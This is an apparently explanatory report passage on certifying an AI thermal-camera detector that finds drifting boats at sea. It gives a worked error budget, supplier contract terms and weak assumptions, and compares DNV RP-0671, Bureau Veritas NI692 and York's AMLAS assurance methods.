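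The owner and the flag state agree that the system must report at least nine in ten drifting boats before they are within a mile of the ship, in visibility of at least five miles and with no more than one false alarm in four hours. The ship sails at 10 knots, so it covers that mile in six minutes, enough time for the officer on the bridge to assess a drifting boat and turn away. A boat approaching at 10 knots would leave the officer three minutes, so the owner limits the claim to drifting boats.

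The people in the boat have the most to lose but take no part in these talks. A sea rescue service or a yachting association could speak for them. The officer wants few false alarms and the owner wants to keep the ship's speed, so setting the detector's threshold means balancing stakeholders' interests as well as making a technical choice.

The detector has more agency than the system's advisory role suggests, because an officer looking into the dark will very rarely see an unlit boat a mile away and so cannot correct a miss. Markussen and colleagues make a similar point about oil and gas plants. A protective measure is reliable only if something independent of the AI can reveal the danger, and software may raise no alarm when it meets a situation outside its training.

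Two thermal cameras, mounted 15 metres above the water, each spread 1,280 pixels over six degrees. Together they cover about 195 metres to either side of the ship's course at one nautical mile. A boat drifting across at one knot moves 185 metres in six minutes, so the view is just wide enough to cover that drift. If the boat stands one metre above the water, it appears about six pixels high at 1.1 nautical miles, and 36 pixels wide from the side or 12 from the bow.

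Waves complicate the claim because, at this distance, a crest 1.25 metres above the trough can hide the whole boat. With waves 25 metres apart, the boat reappears about every four seconds. The system therefore starts searching for the boat at 1.1 miles, 36 seconds or about nine waves before the ship reaches the one-mile limit.

The developer divides the 10% of boats that the system may report late or not at all:

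| Claim | Evidence | Share of boats lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: the boat is at least 6 pixels high and 1 °C warmer or colder than the sea | Measured pixel spacing and image noise; the temperature difference is an assumption | 2% |
| Detector: it reports such a boat by one mile | 124 sealed night encounters, each with a different boat, two reported late | 5% |
| Fusion: it shows the report within 15 seconds, even if radar and AIS show nothing | 600 replays with varied radar and AIS data, none lost | 0.5% |
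| Monitor: it warns the officer when salt or haze spoils the picture | 11 staged faults, all noticed | 2% |

The monitor's share is the product of two rates. Salt or haze spoils the picture for about 8% of night hours, and a monitor that caught 11 out of 11 such faults could still miss up to 24% of them, which gives about 2%. When the monitor raises a warning, the claim no longer applies and the ship slows down.

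The shares add up to 9.5%, just under the limit. The total cannot exceed this sum, whether or not the failures coincide. Each of the three measured shares is an upper bound at 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. Raising that to 95% would take more trials. For a 5% share, the developer would need 80 encounters without a miss instead of 59.

*The missing link* (2021) similarly derives requirements for a car's pedestrian detector from the requirement that the car stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. One is that the detector place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. For the ship, the requirement to report the boat by one mile leads to a minimum number of pixels and a maximum delay in the fusion software.

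### The contract between camera maker and integrator

The integrator is the company that joins the cameras, the network, the radar and the display. Its contract with the camera maker might contain these terms:

| The camera maker guarantees | As long as the integrator |
|---|---|
| At least 213 pixels per degree, in focus | passes full-size frames to the detector |
| Image noise of at most 0.05 °C | keeps the housing below 40 °C |
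| Less than one pixel of motion blur | holds the camera's movement below 0.4 degrees per second |
| Time stamps correct to 50 milliseconds | supplies the ship's clock signal |
| 60 days' notice of any change to image processing | repeats the camera tests before installing the change |

The last term guards against changes that look like improvements but make detection worse. A noise filter that averages neighbouring pixels makes the picture smoother for people, but it can blur a six-pixel boat into the waves. Without the notice, the maker could install the filter in a routine update, and the detector would start missing boats even though nobody had changed the network.

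Suppose the developer trained the detector on images with 0.05 °C of noise, but the sensor's maker will guarantee only 0.1 °C on warm nights. The parties can buy a better sensor, retrain the detector on noisier images and test it again, or limit the claim to cool weather. Under the contract, they must choose before the ship sails.

### The weakest link

The camera claim assumes that at least 98% of drifting boats differ from the sea by 1 °C or more. Neither party to the contract controls this, and no measurement in the case supports it. The 124 boats in the trial came from local clubs and motored out to the test area, so their engines and hulls were still warm. A boat that has drifted all day with a dead engine may be close to the temperature of the water. If one drifting boat in five is within 1 °C of the sea, the camera claim alone would use twice the total allowance.

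A reviewer looking only at the percentages could easily miss this, because 2% is among the smallest numbers in the table. Marking each entry as measured or assumed would reveal it. So would three-valued logic, in which an undetermined camera claim leaves the top claim undetermined.

ISO's night-vision test deals with this problem by leaving its metal target in the sea for at least 24 hours. The developer can anchor trial boats with their engines off for a day, measure their temperature and repeat the runs. On board, the monitor can compare air and water temperatures and warn the officer when they are nearly equal, since a cold boat is then hardest to find. Temperature does not affect radar, but radar can count toward the argument only after the developer has run a trial to count the boats that both sensors miss.

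### Keeping the case up to date

Suppose the owner collects reliable records of 30 more drifting boats during the first winter, and the system reports five of them late. Combined with the trial, that makes seven late reports in 154 encounters, and the upper bound for the detector rises from 5% to about 8.4%. The shares now add up to 12.9%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the network's weights have not changed.

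The owner can slow the ship to 7 knots at night, so that it covers only 0.7 miles in six minutes, and restate the claim for that range. The developer then has to recalculate the detector's results at 0.7 miles from the recordings and redo the sum. The camera's guarantees and the contract stay the same.

DNV (2023) gives a broader reason for repeating the work. DNV's conventional certificates normally last three to five years, but it argues that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system, because such systems "change within milliseconds". Most ship detectors do not change that way, since their weights stay fixed until the maker installs an update. Even so, new boats, new waters or an ageing lens can make an old test result misleading, and a record of missed boats can show that it was wrong.

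DNV (2026) went further in a March position paper, arguing that one-time assurance is not enough and recommending four foundations: a model of the whole system, a modular risk model, arguments that link claims to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's work on AI assurance, said that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero". The summary of the paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, adds that assurance methods have to work with MLOps, the routine engineering of deploying, monitoring and updating models.

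Continuous assurance has a practical limit at sea because an unlit boat that nobody detects leaves no record, so the owner still has to occasionally stage encounters.

### Bureau Veritas and the York method

Bureau Veritas' guidance note NI692 describes what to submit in more detail than DNV's public material does. It lists 18 documents, from the operational context and risk assessment to monitoring and maintenance. It divides responsibility between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who adapts, operates and supervises it. The deployer must test the system in real conditions, in each state of the operational envelope, and show that operators can stop it at any time.

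The note excludes the integration of machine-learning systems as components in larger systems. It would suit the detector in the worked case, but the fusion claim and the contract with the camera maker would fall outside it. This boundary is odd because many of the note's own examples come from a navigation system that combines radar, lidar and cameras, and its validation list includes a check that the system is compatible with "the broader system".

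NI692 includes a sample evaluation report with example thresholds. It requires an accuracy of at least 0.90, an accuracy of at least 0.80 on inputs unlike the training data, and a mean overlap of at least 0.75 between predicted and true boxes. The overlap threshold would be a poor fit for the six-metre boat, since a box placed one pixel too low would fail it. The deployer sets the criteria for the system in operation, and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. For instance, it might consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 too high.

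Under NI692, a system needs new approval when a change affects its operational context. Other updates need documentation and a fresh evaluation. One example update retrains a detector to find small vessels better at night and in moderate fog. If the approved context already included night and fog, the retrained network might not need new approval, even though it could now miss boats that the old one found. A developer using NI692 should therefore agree with the classification society that every change to the weights triggers a replay of the sealed recordings.

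AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a journal paper by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, presents the method, which has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a ready-made pattern for its part of the argument, so developers do not have to invent the structure.

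*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. This is the closest example for a ship's detector, though the car's detector only has to find one kind of object at short range. No one appears to have published an AMLAS case for a ship's lookout.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the nearest marine example, a safety argument for a learned component in a simulated underwater vehicle that follows waypoints, inspects equipment and docks by itself. The study starts with a structured search for hazards, traces how faults could combine to cause them, and discusses how to derive a numerical safety target for the whole system. A ship's developer could use the same steps to justify a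 figure such as "nine in ten", which DNV's process leaves to the parties.

A developer can combine the methods by using RP-0671 for the whole system and the contracts, AMLAS as a pattern for the detector's branch of the assurance case, and NI692's list to check for missing documents. Markussen and colleagues list both AMLAS and RP-0671 as relevant guidance.

### Criticisms of DNV's approach

The most serious objection to RP-0671 is that it sets no numerical thresholds. It describes how to develop requirements for each case, so two makers could both follow it, one accepting a miss rate of 2% and the other 20%. DNV has a good reason for this, since no single figure could suit a harbour ferry, a tanker and a medical device, all of which fall within the document's scope. But without thresholds, a flag state has no basis for comparing two ships. Vogler and colleagues at DNV say that the industry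 still needs more detailed quantitative metrics and standardised tests for autonomous ships. Until these exist, the flag state should require the top claim to include a miss rate, a range and a false-alarm limit.

Using the recommended practices is voluntary, so a maker with weak evidence can ignore them. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), DNV wrote RP-0671 in response to the EU's AI Act and to customers' need for trust, because the Act has no specific guidelines on how to demonstrate conformity. That gives makers in many industries a reason to use the document, but the reason is weaker at sea because the Act exempts products under the Marine Equipment Directive from most of its provisions. A flag state can still make the method binding for a particular ship by agreeing with the applicant to use it.

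Restricted access is harder to defend. DNV calls its copies "complimentary", but readers need a subscription to its rules database and must request the 2026 position paper. An approach that puts stakeholders first should be open to a sailing club or a fishermen's association, which may want to know how a passing ship's detector was approved. Bureau Veritas, by contrast, publishes NI692 on its website. DNV says RP-0671 appears in the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, published by DSIT, but a listing is not a government endorsement.

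DNV also has a commercial interest. It writes the guidance, sells courses on it and approves ships, and DNV staff advise flag states in IMO's discussions of the MASS Code. In its summary of RP-0671, DNV says better assurance tools "will almost certainly open up opportunities" for such services. Classification societies have long combined these roles, which brings experience from real projects into the rules. It also gives DNV a reason to prefer a method that needs frequent expert review.

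There are some safeguards. DNV planned to release the draft of RP-0671 for external comment in early 2023, any organisation may use the document without hiring DNV, and the flag state has the final decision. In the worked case, the flag state could also have a separate test house hold the sealed recordings and choose the trial boats. An outside reviewer with no stake in the approval would be more likely to ask how warm those boats were.
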